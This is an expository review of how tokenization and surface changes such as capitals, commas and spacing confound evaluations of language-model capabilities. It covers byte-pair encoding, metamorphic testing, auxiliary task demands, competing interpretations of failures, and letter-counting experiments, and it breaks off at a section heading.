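# Tokenization and surface-format effects in tests of language model capabilities

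## How text becomes tokens, and why that matters when a test is rewritten

Tokenization converts text into the numbers that a language model processes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives only these numbers. To test a capability such as arithmetic or reasoning by analogy, evaluators often make a change to a problem that people would find trivial and check whether the model still solves it. But a change that barely affects the task for a person may give the model a very different sequence of numbers, so a wrong answer then has more than one possible explanation.

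Capital letters are a simple case. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, printed the output of the tokenizer of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, for the sentence "This is a string, or is it?" and for a copy with scattered capitals. Leaving out the marker that opens every sequence, the numbers line up as follows:

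| Piece of text | Ordinary spelling | Scattered capitals |
|---|---|---|
| This | 1596 | 235251, 11446 |
| is | 603 | 2125 |
| a | 476 | 476 |
| string | 2067 | 485, 3475, 8642 |
| , | 235269 | 235269 |
| or | 689 | 689 |
| is | 603 | 496, 235277 |
| it | 665 | 1165 |
| ? | 235336 | 235336 |

Four of the original's nine tokens keep their numbers in the copy, and nine new tokens replace the other five, for a total of thirteen. (The second "is" appears in lower case in the printed copy, but its numbers differ from those in the original, so at least one capital was probably lost in printing.) Fragmentation is the number of tokens a stretch of text takes, relative to its words or to its usual form, and here it rises by almost half.

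A space can have a similar effect. In an example from OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, "red" in the middle of a sentence is token 2266, "Red" in the same position is 2297, and "Red" at the start of a sentence, with no space before it, is 7738. These numbers come from one tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, another may split and number the same words differently.

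### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to machine translation. Translation systems then typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside it. A vocabulary of word pieces lets a system represent a rare word as a sequence of known parts. Sennrich and his co-authors built these pieces up from characters, while OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) built them from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a tokenizer that includes all of them can encode any text.

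For example, a tiny corpus might contain the word "hat" four times, "cat" twice and "chat" once. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values, and each word starts as a sequence of single bytes. The algorithm counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again.

| Stage | hat (4 times) | cat (2 times) | chat (once) | Most frequent pair |
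|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h, a, t | c, a, t | c, h, a, t | a + t (7) |
| After merge 1 | h, at | c, at | c, h, at | h + at (5) |
| After merge 2 | hat | c, at | c, hat | c + at (2) |
| After merge 3 | hat | cat | c, hat | |

The vocabulary now contains the 256 bytes plus "at", "hat" and "cat", for a total of 259 entries. Developers choose how many merges to perform, and real vocabularies are far larger. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*).

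To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The order matters because later merges use the products of earlier ones, so "hat" can form only once "at" exists. The word "that", which does not occur in the corpus, starts as t, h, a, t, becomes t, h, at after the first merge, and ends as t, hat after the second. "Hat" ends as H, at, while "hAt" and "tah" ("hat" reversed) each remain in three pieces. A person can see at a glance that "Hat", "hAt" and "tah" are forms of "hat", but none of their token sequences contains the token "hat".

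The procedure depends on frequency, so common strings tend to become one token and rare strings several. For this reason, *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, describes most tokenizers as compressors. Which strings are common depends on the text the tokenizer learned from. A tokenizer that learned from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it than one that learned from edited prose.

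Developers train the tokenizer separately from the model, sometimes on a different collection of texts. The model has a table with one row of adjustable values per token, and a token's number only selects a row. The number 2067 doesn't show that its piece of text has six letters or that one of them is a g. Any information about spelling has to enter the model's parameters through training.

### Spaces, punctuation and digits

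Before any merges, most tokenizers use a fixed pattern to cut the text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenization. Merges can then happen only inside a chunk. GPT-2's designers added such a pattern because plain byte-pair encoding wasted vocabulary slots on variants like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Their pattern separates letters, digits and punctuation, and attaches a single space to the word or number that follows it. Later tokenizers kept the attached space. GPT-4's tokenizer turns "Hello world!" into the token IDs 9906, 1917 and 0, and *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) points out that 1917 stands for "world" together with the space before it.

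Small changes in formatting can change how these patterns split text. GPT-2's pattern keeps the "'s" in "how's" together only if the apostrophe is the plain keyboard character and the s is lowercase. In "HOW'S", or with a typographic apostrophe, the apostrophe becomes its own chunk, as Karpathy and Turgutlu show. GPT-4's pattern ignores case here, so changing "how's" to "HOW'S" changes where the word is split in GPT-2 but not in GPT-4.

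Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. In GPT-2, the merges determine the split, so 127 is one token and 677 is two. GPT-4's pattern takes up to three digits at a time from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. According to *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a tokenization library's documentation on docs.rs, Llama 3 and Mistral v3 use GPT-4's pattern, and Qwen 2 uses a variant that takes one digit at a time.

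### One canonical tokenization and many others

Once training has fixed the pattern and the merges, the tokenizer always encodes the same text as the same tokens. This sequence, the text's canonical tokenization, is usually one of many that spell the text. With the toy vocabulary above, "hat" could also be the two tokens h, at or the three tokens h, a, t. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the word "cat" with its leading space can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at".

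*The Tokens Remember* (2026) defines a tokenization of a string x as any sequence of vocabulary tokens v₁, …, vₘ that gives x when joined end to end. The tokenizer maps x to one of these sequences, and the paper calls all the others non-canonical. The number of tokenizations grows quickly as the string gets longer. In the toy vocabulary, each extra "hat" triples the count, from three for "hat" to nine for "hathat" and twenty-seven for "hathathat". Real vocabularies behave in the same way, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) describes the space of possible tokenizations as exponential.

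*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses a diagram to represent all the valid tokenizations of a string. Each token is a link from one position in the string to a later one, and every path from the beginning to the end is one tokenization. Researchers can pick a path at random or take the one that moves one character at a time.

Ordinary training shows a model only canonical sequences. The model can still take noncanonical sequences as input, because every token in them has a row in its embedding table. It can also produce them, because a standard model assigns some probability to every token sequence, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes.

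A researcher who can feed token numbers directly into a model can therefore change the tokens without changing any characters in the text. Changing "hat" to "hAt", by contrast, produces a different text with its own canonical tokenization. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses typing errors, which alter the visible text, as a baseline for retokenization, which alters only where the text is split into tokens.

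### Metamorphic relations and what they assume

Testing by rewriting comes from software engineering. Testers often cannot say what a program's correct output is for a given input, but they may know how two outputs should be related. Chen, Cheung and Yiu built a method on this in a 1998 report, which they put online in 2020 as *Metamorphic Testing*. The tester takes a test that the program appears to have passed, constructs new inputs from it, and compares the new outputs with the old one. The rule behind this comparison, called a metamorphic relation, is how the correct answer should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of a function f over several inputs and their outputs. With a source input x₁ and a follow-up input x₂, the relation constrains x₁, x₂, f(x₁) and f(x₂)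 together, and a correct f never violates it.

Swapping the two numbers in the question "What is 1200 + 34?" should not change the answer, and raising 34 to 35 should raise the answer by one. An evaluator can check a model against both rules without knowing the sum. Writing 1200 as 1,200 should not change the answer either, but here the evaluator usually also assumes that anyone who can add 1200 and 34 can add 1,200 and 34. A change like this is a capability-preserving transformation, which is a change to the input that is meant to leave the tested capability sufficient for success.

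The method suits language models because their open-ended output makes it hard to specify one exact expected answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this difficulty central to its case. In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) offer a set of templates for the method. The most widely used has the form M(input, prompt) = M(P(input), prompt), where M is the model, the prompt is the instruction and P is some alteration of the input text. A companion template replaces the equals sign with ≠ for alterations that change the meaning, such as replacing a word with its antonym. METAL counts synonyms and extra spaces as meaning-preserving, along with swapped, deleted and shuffled characters and "leet" spelling, which writes "leet" as "l33t". These labels concern the text. P turns one text into another, and the templates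 have no term for what happens to the tokens.

That would hardly matter for ordinary software, where a violated relation proves that at least one output is wrong and programmers can look for the fault. Evaluators use capability tests to draw a stronger conclusion. If a model answers the question about 1200 correctly and misses the one about 1,200, the evaluator wants to infer something about addition. This inference assumes that the rewrite changed nothing else the model needs to succeed, which the relation does not guarantee. A confound is another difference between the two versions that could cause the failure by itself. The comma introduces one, because GPT-4's pattern splits 1200 into 120 and 0 but splits 1,200 into 1, a comma and 200. The model therefore has to assemble the same quantity from different parts.

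Careful experiments with prose run into the same difficulty. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares rewrites that keep the meaning with edits that change it and with superficial controls, but acknowledges that its alterations still "mix content changes with surface changes" and so cannot isolate the effect of meaning.

### Token boundaries, rarity and work

A rewrite may change the text's token boundaries, its frequency in training data, and the work needed to solve the problem. Test results are hard to interpret mostly because a rewrite can change all of these at once.

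Token boundaries are the places where the tokenizer splits text. Retokenization moves these boundaries without changing the text, so *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* treats any resulting difference in output as pure sensitivity to tokenization. This is the cleanest available way to separate the effects of tokenization from those of the text, but it also gives the model a token sequence that never appeared in ordinary training, even though the text is as common as before.

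Rewriting a problem can make its phrasing rarer without changing how the important parts are split into tokens. "Of 1200 and 34, the sum is what?" uses everyday words and contains the same numbers, split in the same way. But hardly anyone phrases a sum like that, so a model trained on what people write will have had few similar examples.

The work needed to solve the problem includes every step from the question to the answer. Replacing 1200 with 1288 keeps the token boundary after the third digit, and the new sum is presumably about as rare as the old one, but the addition now requires two carries. A rewrite can also introduce steps unrelated to addition. If a question gives the numbers backwards, as 0021 and 43, and asks for the ordinary sum, the solver must restore them before adding. People have to do this too, but moved token boundaries add no work for a human reader, so an evaluator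 who judges a rewrite's difficulty by trying it personally will miss them.

The backwards sum makes three changes at once. It adds a step, it is a rare way to write a problem, and it puts the digits into different tokens, since 0021 becomes 002 and 1. The effects of rarity and token boundaries are especially hard to separate because byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings few tokens, so an edit that makes a text unusual also tends to split it into more tokens. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses this connection to estimate, with little computation, how closely a text resembles a model's training data. The estimate can only be rough, because the tokenizer may have learned from different texts than the model did, and pre-tokenization splits some very common strings by rule. For example, most tokenizers cannot make "New York" a single token because pre-tokenization splits it at the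 space.

Scattered capitals make text only slightly harder for a person to read, but they move the token boundaries and produce spellings that rarely occur in ordinary writing. If a model solves a problem in normal type and fails it in scattered capitals, either change could be the cause, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

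## Three views of what a failure after a surface change shows

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model fails a problem only after a surface change, and most hold something close to one of three views. The access view is that tokenization kept the model from accessing the content of the changed text, so the wrong answer is weak evidence about the capability under test. The later-fault view is that the model received the information but went wrong at a later step, such as counting. The robustness view is that a capability that disappears after a harmless rewrite was never the one the evaluator claimed to have found, whatever caused the failure.

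### The access view

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in a lecture on tokenizers. In the text version, Karpathy and Turgutlu make the serious claim that many problems which seem to come from the neural network really come from tokenization. They list failures as questions, such as why models cannot spell, cannot reverse a string and are bad at simple arithmetic, and answer each one with the word "Tokenization". The list is partly a joke, since its last question is about the root of suffering. Willison (2024) noted that the lecture's closing section helps explain why models fail to reverse strings and get confused by arithmetic.

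On this view, a large model's failure to reverse a word doesn't show that it is incapable of reversal, because it never received the individual letters. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, "strawberry" with the space before it is token 101830. A person counting the r's in the word can look at its ten letters, but the model receives only the number and has to rely on what it learned about that token in training. A much smaller model that took single characters as input could reverse a string easily.

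*Say Anything but This* (2026) extends the argument from spelling to reasoning. It tests whether a model can replace certain words in a passage and leave the rest unchanged. In some answers, the model produced new token numbers for a target word, but they decoded to the same letters, so a reader would see no replacement. The paper concludes that tokenization is a hidden contributor to reasoning failures. This kind of error is possible only because the same text can have more than one token sequence. However, replacing words is very different from the reasoning that most capability tests target.

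*SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tasks, recommends that evaluators break results down by how the inputs tokenize, because they may otherwise mistake an effect of the model's tokenizer for a lack of capability.

Critics of the access view reply that models can learn how words are spelled even though the input doesn't show the individual letters. People can likewise count the r's in a word they have only heard, because they know how to spell it. When a model writes out "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter gets its own token, which the model can then read from its own output. On this account, tokenization makes the letters harder to access but not inaccessible. Holders of the access view can accept this and still make the weaker claim that the test requires models to take a step that people do not have to take.

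### Auxiliary demands

Such a step is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The idea comes from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a test because they did not understand the question or could not remember several pieces of information at once, and psychologists have long argued about how many failures have such causes.

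Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but it still measures arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems changes the task demands, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

Their experiments measured four abilities, each with a more demanding method and a less demanding one.

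| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the effect of the method depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (z = 2.63, p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the probability of the word | Yes (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) |
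| Grammar | Answer a question about which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (z = 2.00, p = 0.046) |

In the analogy problems, the model has to infer the pattern in a grid of digits and continue it. The reflective problems have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think it costs $3.

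Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They predicted that the more demanding method would reduce small models' performance more than large models'. For three of the abilities, they measured this reduction, the demand gap, as a difference in log odds, which for an accuracy of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A hypothetical model that scores 80% when it chooses an answer and 50% when it writes one has a demand gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. For word prediction, they used the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

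The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The exception in the statistics was reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The trend was also flat in some model families, most often Pythia. Training had a similar effect to size. The researchers tested analogies and word prediction at ten points during the training of OLMo 7B, and in both cases the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier.

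These results are good evidence that a test can hide an ability. But none of the experiments changed how the tokenizer split a problem, so applying the results to changes in commas or capitals is an argument by analogy. If the analogy holds, it also limits the access view. The gap narrowed with model size, so auxiliary demands should explain fewer failures in a large model than in a small one.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, draw a general rule from cases like these. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. Researchers rarely assume this about people, such as a well-prepared student who fails an exam out of nervousness. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a task demand can excuse a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent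 of the capability under test. The questions about grammar meet both conditions, because they lower accuracy and commenting on grammar is a different skill from being sensitive to it.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that comparing models with humans is meaningful only if both face similar auxiliary demands. They base this on a dispute about nested sentences, in which other clauses separate a subject from its verb. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled such sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

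This is difficult to arrange because a step that is trivial for people may not be for a model. In the dispute over analogies in a shuffled alphabet, for example, models may have to count positions that people can follow by eye. According to Millière and Rathkopf, an evaluator should check whether the parts of the system that caused the failure are the same parts that explain its successes. If they differ, the demand is auxiliary.

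This test is hard to apply cleanly to tokenization. When a model gets a sum with 1,200 wrong, the likely causes are its learned values for the tokens 1, comma and 200, and the layers that combine them into a quantity. But correct answers about 1200 also depend on learned token values, and probably on many of the same layers, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model has separate parts for reading numbers and adding them. An evaluator could also explain away any failure by naming another demand, so the argument needs evidence that the model succeeds once that demand is removed.

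### The later-fault view

People who hold this view agree that surface changes disrupt models, but they doubt that the models lose the content of the text. Xu and Ma attribute the failures to errors in counting, while McCoy and colleagues attribute them to a tendency to favour answers that are likely in ordinary text. Another possibility is that a model computes the correct answer internally and a later process suppresses it.

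If a model fails to answer a problem directly but solves it step by step, then the problem's tokens carried enough information. Millière and Rathkopf describe an especially clean case involving Huginn-0125, a model that can process the same input repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars who had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The input was identical each time, so the early error must have come from too little processing.

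Suppression also has a precedent in small networks that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers found that a network could contain a general method for these sums and still get new ones wrong because memorised answers interfered. Its performance improved only after further training had removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite this as an example of what they call mechanistic interference. The example doesn't establish whether anything similar happens when a large language model reads scattered capitals.

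*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces how typing errors and similar noise affect a model's processing. It compares problems the model still solved after the noise was added with problems it solved only before. In the second group, the noise had added more tokens, left fewer of the original tokens in place and drawn more of the model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the input). These differences were clearest when the noise was light or moderate. The paper describes a sequence of fragmentation, then misplaced attention, then faulty reasoning. Supporters of the later-fault view can cite the misplaced attention, though it follows the fragmentation that supporters of the access view can cite.

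Proving that a model read the text correctly and failed at a later step does not settle whether it lacks the tested capability. Miscounting letters is a capability failure if the test was about counting letters. But if the test was about analogies and the model miscounted on the way to the answer, counting was an auxiliary demand, and the failure does not show that the model lacks the tested capability, as on the access view. The remedies still differ, since clearer input should help a model that cannot read the text but not one that reads it correctly and then miscounts.

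### The robustness view

Some researchers include robustness in the definition of a capability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about transferring capabilities from one model to another, a capability is a measurable behaviour with a score m. To have it, a model M must satisfy

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where E is the average over queries q and prompts p, and τ is a baseline. The score must also stay significantly above this baseline when the queries and prompts change in minor ways. A model that adds 1200 and 34 but fails with 1,200 does not meet this standard if the comma counts as a minor change.

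The practical case for the view is that users deal with the whole system. They type commas, capitals and spelling mistakes, and they cannot choose the tokenizer. If a comma throws off an accounting tool, its user gets a wrong total even if the model can add.

In 2023, layout alone could make a large difference to a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering around a problem. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median difference between the best and the worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the difference reached 76 points. With 320 layouts per task, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When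 one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time.

One of their examples shows why such a drop is hard to interpret. The task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would give about 25%, so a model that merely lacked the capability should not have scored 4.3%. The colons seem to have led the model to particular wrong answers, which fits the later-fault view better than the claim that the model could not do the task. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of scores over plausible layouts, and they consider robustness crucial for anyone who claims that a model has a general ability. They accept a test in a single layout for a developer who needs only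 one that works.

The largest body of evidence about rewriting comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two things in a text. Across 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%.

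The rates for some of the relations that should leave the answer unchanged were as follows:

| Change to the input | Violations |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| Capitalisation | 10% |
| "Leet" spelling (l33t) | 11% |
| Added spaces | 12% |
| Shuffled characters | 15% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Swapped characters | 18% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |
| Characters replaced at random | 23% |

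The first row matters most for interpreting the others. Even when the models received the same input twice, the test recorded a violation 10% of the time, because the answers varied from run to run or because the automatic comparison misjudged them. The rate for capitalisation is no higher, although the comparison is approximate because question answering and sentence comparison made up a larger share of the capitalisation tests. An evaluator who finds that a model violates the capitalisation rule 10% of the time may therefore have measured only run-to-run variation and comparison errors.

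Many of the violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which some people would not recognise either. Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers. It sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer is unknown, and it treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory even when both were correct. The researchers drew equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of genuine faults among all violations may differ from 62%.

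Many violations also did not recur consistently. The researchers repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs, while 62% failed in at least six. A single wrong answer after a rewrite is therefore weak evidence even for the robustness view. Supporting that view requires a harmless rewrite and a higher failure rate than on unchanged input.

A different objection concerns dangerous capabilities. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon cannot rely on its failure on oddly formatted requests, because the person asking can change the format. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes absent capabilities from latent ones, which the right prompt can still bring out. A latent capability may be of little use to someone who needs dependable answers, but it may matter more than average performance to someone assessing danger.

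### Which disagreements are about words

Part of the dispute between the access view and the robustness view disappears once both sides define their terms. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's capability on a task X as the probability of success when the evaluator controls the task's prerequisites:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

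X = 1 means that the model succeeds at the task, A is the state of the prerequisites, and "do" means that the evaluator sets this state rather than observing it. The result is the model's natural capability if the evaluator supplies nothing, and its intrinsic capability if the evaluator supplies the prerequisites correctly. Suppose a model gets 60% of sums with commas right by itself, and 95% when the evaluator also gives it the correct reading of each number. The access view is about the 95% and the robustness view is about the 60%, so the two figures don't conflict.

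*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two other meanings of "capability". In the first, a capability is always relative to a set of inputs. The statement f|_A ≈ g means that model f behaves like the function g on the inputs in A, so a model can be capable of adding plain numerals but not numerals with commas. In the second, a capability is a computation inside the model. A model can add if any part of it can perform addition, no matter when that part is active.

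Philosophers have a related way to analyse ability, by asking whether a person would succeed if they tried. In a version for machine learning models, a model can add, for example, if under some conditions it reliably gets the sum right whenever its output is best explained as an attempt to add. To check that explanation, an evaluator changes the numbers, which should change the answer, and separately changes only the wording, which should not.

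Some of these disagreements are verbal. Whether the tokenizer is part of the model or one of the test conditions is largely a matter of convention. It makes sense to treat it as part of the model if evaluators use the same tokenizer in every test, and as a condition if they vary it. A model may also be able to add in general but not in a product where every number is written with commas. The access view and the robustness view then describe different abilities, so they do not contradict each other.

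Other disagreements are about facts, including how often users write numbers with commas and whether the model adds reliably under at least some conditions. The hardest factual question is why the model got the original sum right. If its answer changes when only a comma changes, it has failed the second check, which also casts doubt on its correct answer about 1200. It may have memorised that sum, or learned a shortcut that works for common ways of writing numbers. It may also add correctly but misread the comma. All three explanations predict the same pair of answers, and we can't choose between them by defining capability differently.

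### Four questions that divide the views

Further experiments can help decide between these views. The table below lists four questions and the answer to expect under each view. The robustness view is a definition and predicts nothing, so its column is based on the factual claim that often comes with it, that the model learned patterns tied to familiar text instead of a general method.

| Question | Access view | Later-fault view | Robustness view |
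|---|---|---|---|
| Can models recover the characters in their tokens? | Often not, or only with extra steps | Usually, even when the final answer is wrong | Perhaps, but only for familiar tokens and formats |
| Do new token boundaries over the same text change the answer? | Yes, often | Rarely, if the model can still recover the text | Yes, because the token sequence is unfamiliar |
| Does help with reading restore success? | Yes | Not unless it also makes the later step easier | Only if it turns the problem back into a familiar one |
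| Does the loss follow fragmentation or the rarity of the text? | Fragmentation | Rarity, if the fault is a pull towards likely answers | Rarity |

No single answer can settle which view is correct. A model that can spell every word in a problem may still fail to use the spelling when the problem requires it, so good spelling would not refute the access view. The task must also be able to distinguish between the views. One task in *SyntaxBench* requires the model to extract part of a string by position, and none of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode solved it. The task requires both knowing the letters and counting them, so the failure is compatible with both the access view and the later-fault view.

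Changing the token boundaries while keeping the text the same is more informative, because any change in the answer must come from the tokens. The test does not show whether the model misread the new tokens or read them correctly but answered differently because they were unfamiliar. Finding out would require a separate question about what the text says.

Helping a model read its input can distinguish the access view from the later-fault view only if the help doesn't also make the rest of the task easier. In an addition problem, repeating 1,200 as 1200 shows the model which number the evaluator means but leaves the addition to the model. When the task is to count the letters in a word, putting spaces between them reveals the letters but also separates them, which makes them easier to count. If the model then succeeds, both views can explain the success.

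Fragmentation and rarity usually rise together, but *SyntaxBench* may help separate their effects. It compares character-level tasks on English words with the same tasks on random strings, which are rarer and would normally split into more tokens. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant in 172 of 197 cases. In the other 25, the random strings were easier 23 times, though one would expect them to be harder if rarity caused the failures. This fits the access view, because shorter tokens leave the model with fewer letters to recover from memory. It also means that fragmentation can help on character-level tasks, though it could hurt on tasks that depend on a word's meaning by breaking up a token that the model knows well.

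The results of Cho and colleagues do not fully fit either pattern. Leet spelling breaks up ordinary words and is rare in most writing, yet it led to fewer violations than synonyms did (11% against 19%). This may be partly because synonyms can change the correct answer. For example, replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the sentiment score the review deserves. To separate the effects of fragmentation and rarity, an evaluator needs texts that have the same correct answer and are equally rare but split into different numbers of tokens. The evaluator also has to test tasks about letters separately from tasks about meaning.

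## Can models read the letters inside their tokens?

The best-known test of whether models can read letters is to ask how many r's are in "strawberry". When nothing comes before the word, GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into str, aw and berry. To answer correctly, a model needs the number of r's in each token (one, zero and two) and has to add them up. It doesn't need the positions of the r's within each token.

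To locate the last r, the model also needs the lengths of str and aw (three letters and two) and that r's position in berry (fourth), which make it the ninth letter of the word. Letter questions therefore draw on three abilities: knowing which letters a token contains, locating a letter, and counting. A model can have one without the others. If it knows how every token is spelled but miscounts, its wrong answer reflects a counting error rather than a failure to read the letters.

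### How models learn spellings they never see

Token numbers carry no spelling, so a model has to learn it from its training text, some of which spells words out. The model also gets indirect clues, because the same word reaches it in many forms. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals and different characters in front, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "hat" is one token and "Hat" is two (H, at). Both may appear in similar sentences, which could lead the model to associate the token "hat" with "at".

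Two studies from 2022 found that models learn about spelling. Itzhak and Levy showed that models with subword tokens can recover correct spellings, according to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026). Kaushal and Mahowald looked for individual letters in token embeddings, the rows of values that a model stores for its tokens. They attributed the models' knowledge of letters to the different ways a tokenizer splits related strings.

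The same variety makes learning inefficient. The word "apple" appears 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, and Rabe and colleagues point out that a model has to learn its spelling separately for each token.

Models can spell words but struggle with most tasks that manipulate letters, according to a summary of benchmark results in *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026). One such benchmark, CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), tests spelling alongside edits such as inserting or deleting a letter. CUTE mostly uses frequent words that are single tokens, so these failures occur even with words whose spelling a model has had many chances to learn.

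### Does separating the letters help?

If tokens hide letters from a model, the model should count letters better when each has its own token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no direct control over the tokens these closed models received, so they changed the text. They wrote each random string of a's and b's in four formats. In a bare string, tokenizers usually merge two to four neighbouring letters. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, but a letter often merges with the space or comma next to it. Putting every letter in quotation marks, with commas in between, gives each letter its own token.

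The researchers used 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. GPT-4o mini either answered immediately or followed a prompt that told it to write down the running count at each step. Its accuracy at counting the a's was as follows:

| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, step by step | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
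| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters helped a great deal when the model counted step by step. When it answered immediately, separating them helped by about 20 points on the shorter strings and hardly at all on the longer ones. When the model miscounted the a's in long bare strings, its total was always too low, as one would expect if it overlooked letters inside its tokens.

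Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar effect. When it counted a's step by step in strings of 30 to 40 letters, it scored 50.6% on bare strings, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the score was slightly lower with quotation marks than with commas because the extra tokens made the reasoning too long.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion, that subword tokenization does not cause models' failures with letters. They asked nine models about 500 English words. On letter counting, GPT-4o scored 82.4%, and the eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a separate test, they overrode the tokenizer so that the word arrived as single characters while the text stayed the same. Neither method brought a noticeable improvement, and some models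 did worse. However, Zheng and colleagues found gains from character-level tokens on some other tasks.

Xu and Ma gave the models film reviews and tweets written character by character and asked about the sentiment. Accuracy fell only a little and stayed far above chance. This is rough evidence that the models can make sense of single characters, since a model can't judge a review without recovering at least some of its words. However, the task requires combining letters into words, while letter counting requires a model to go from a word to its letters.

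### Token length matters more for finding letters than for counting them

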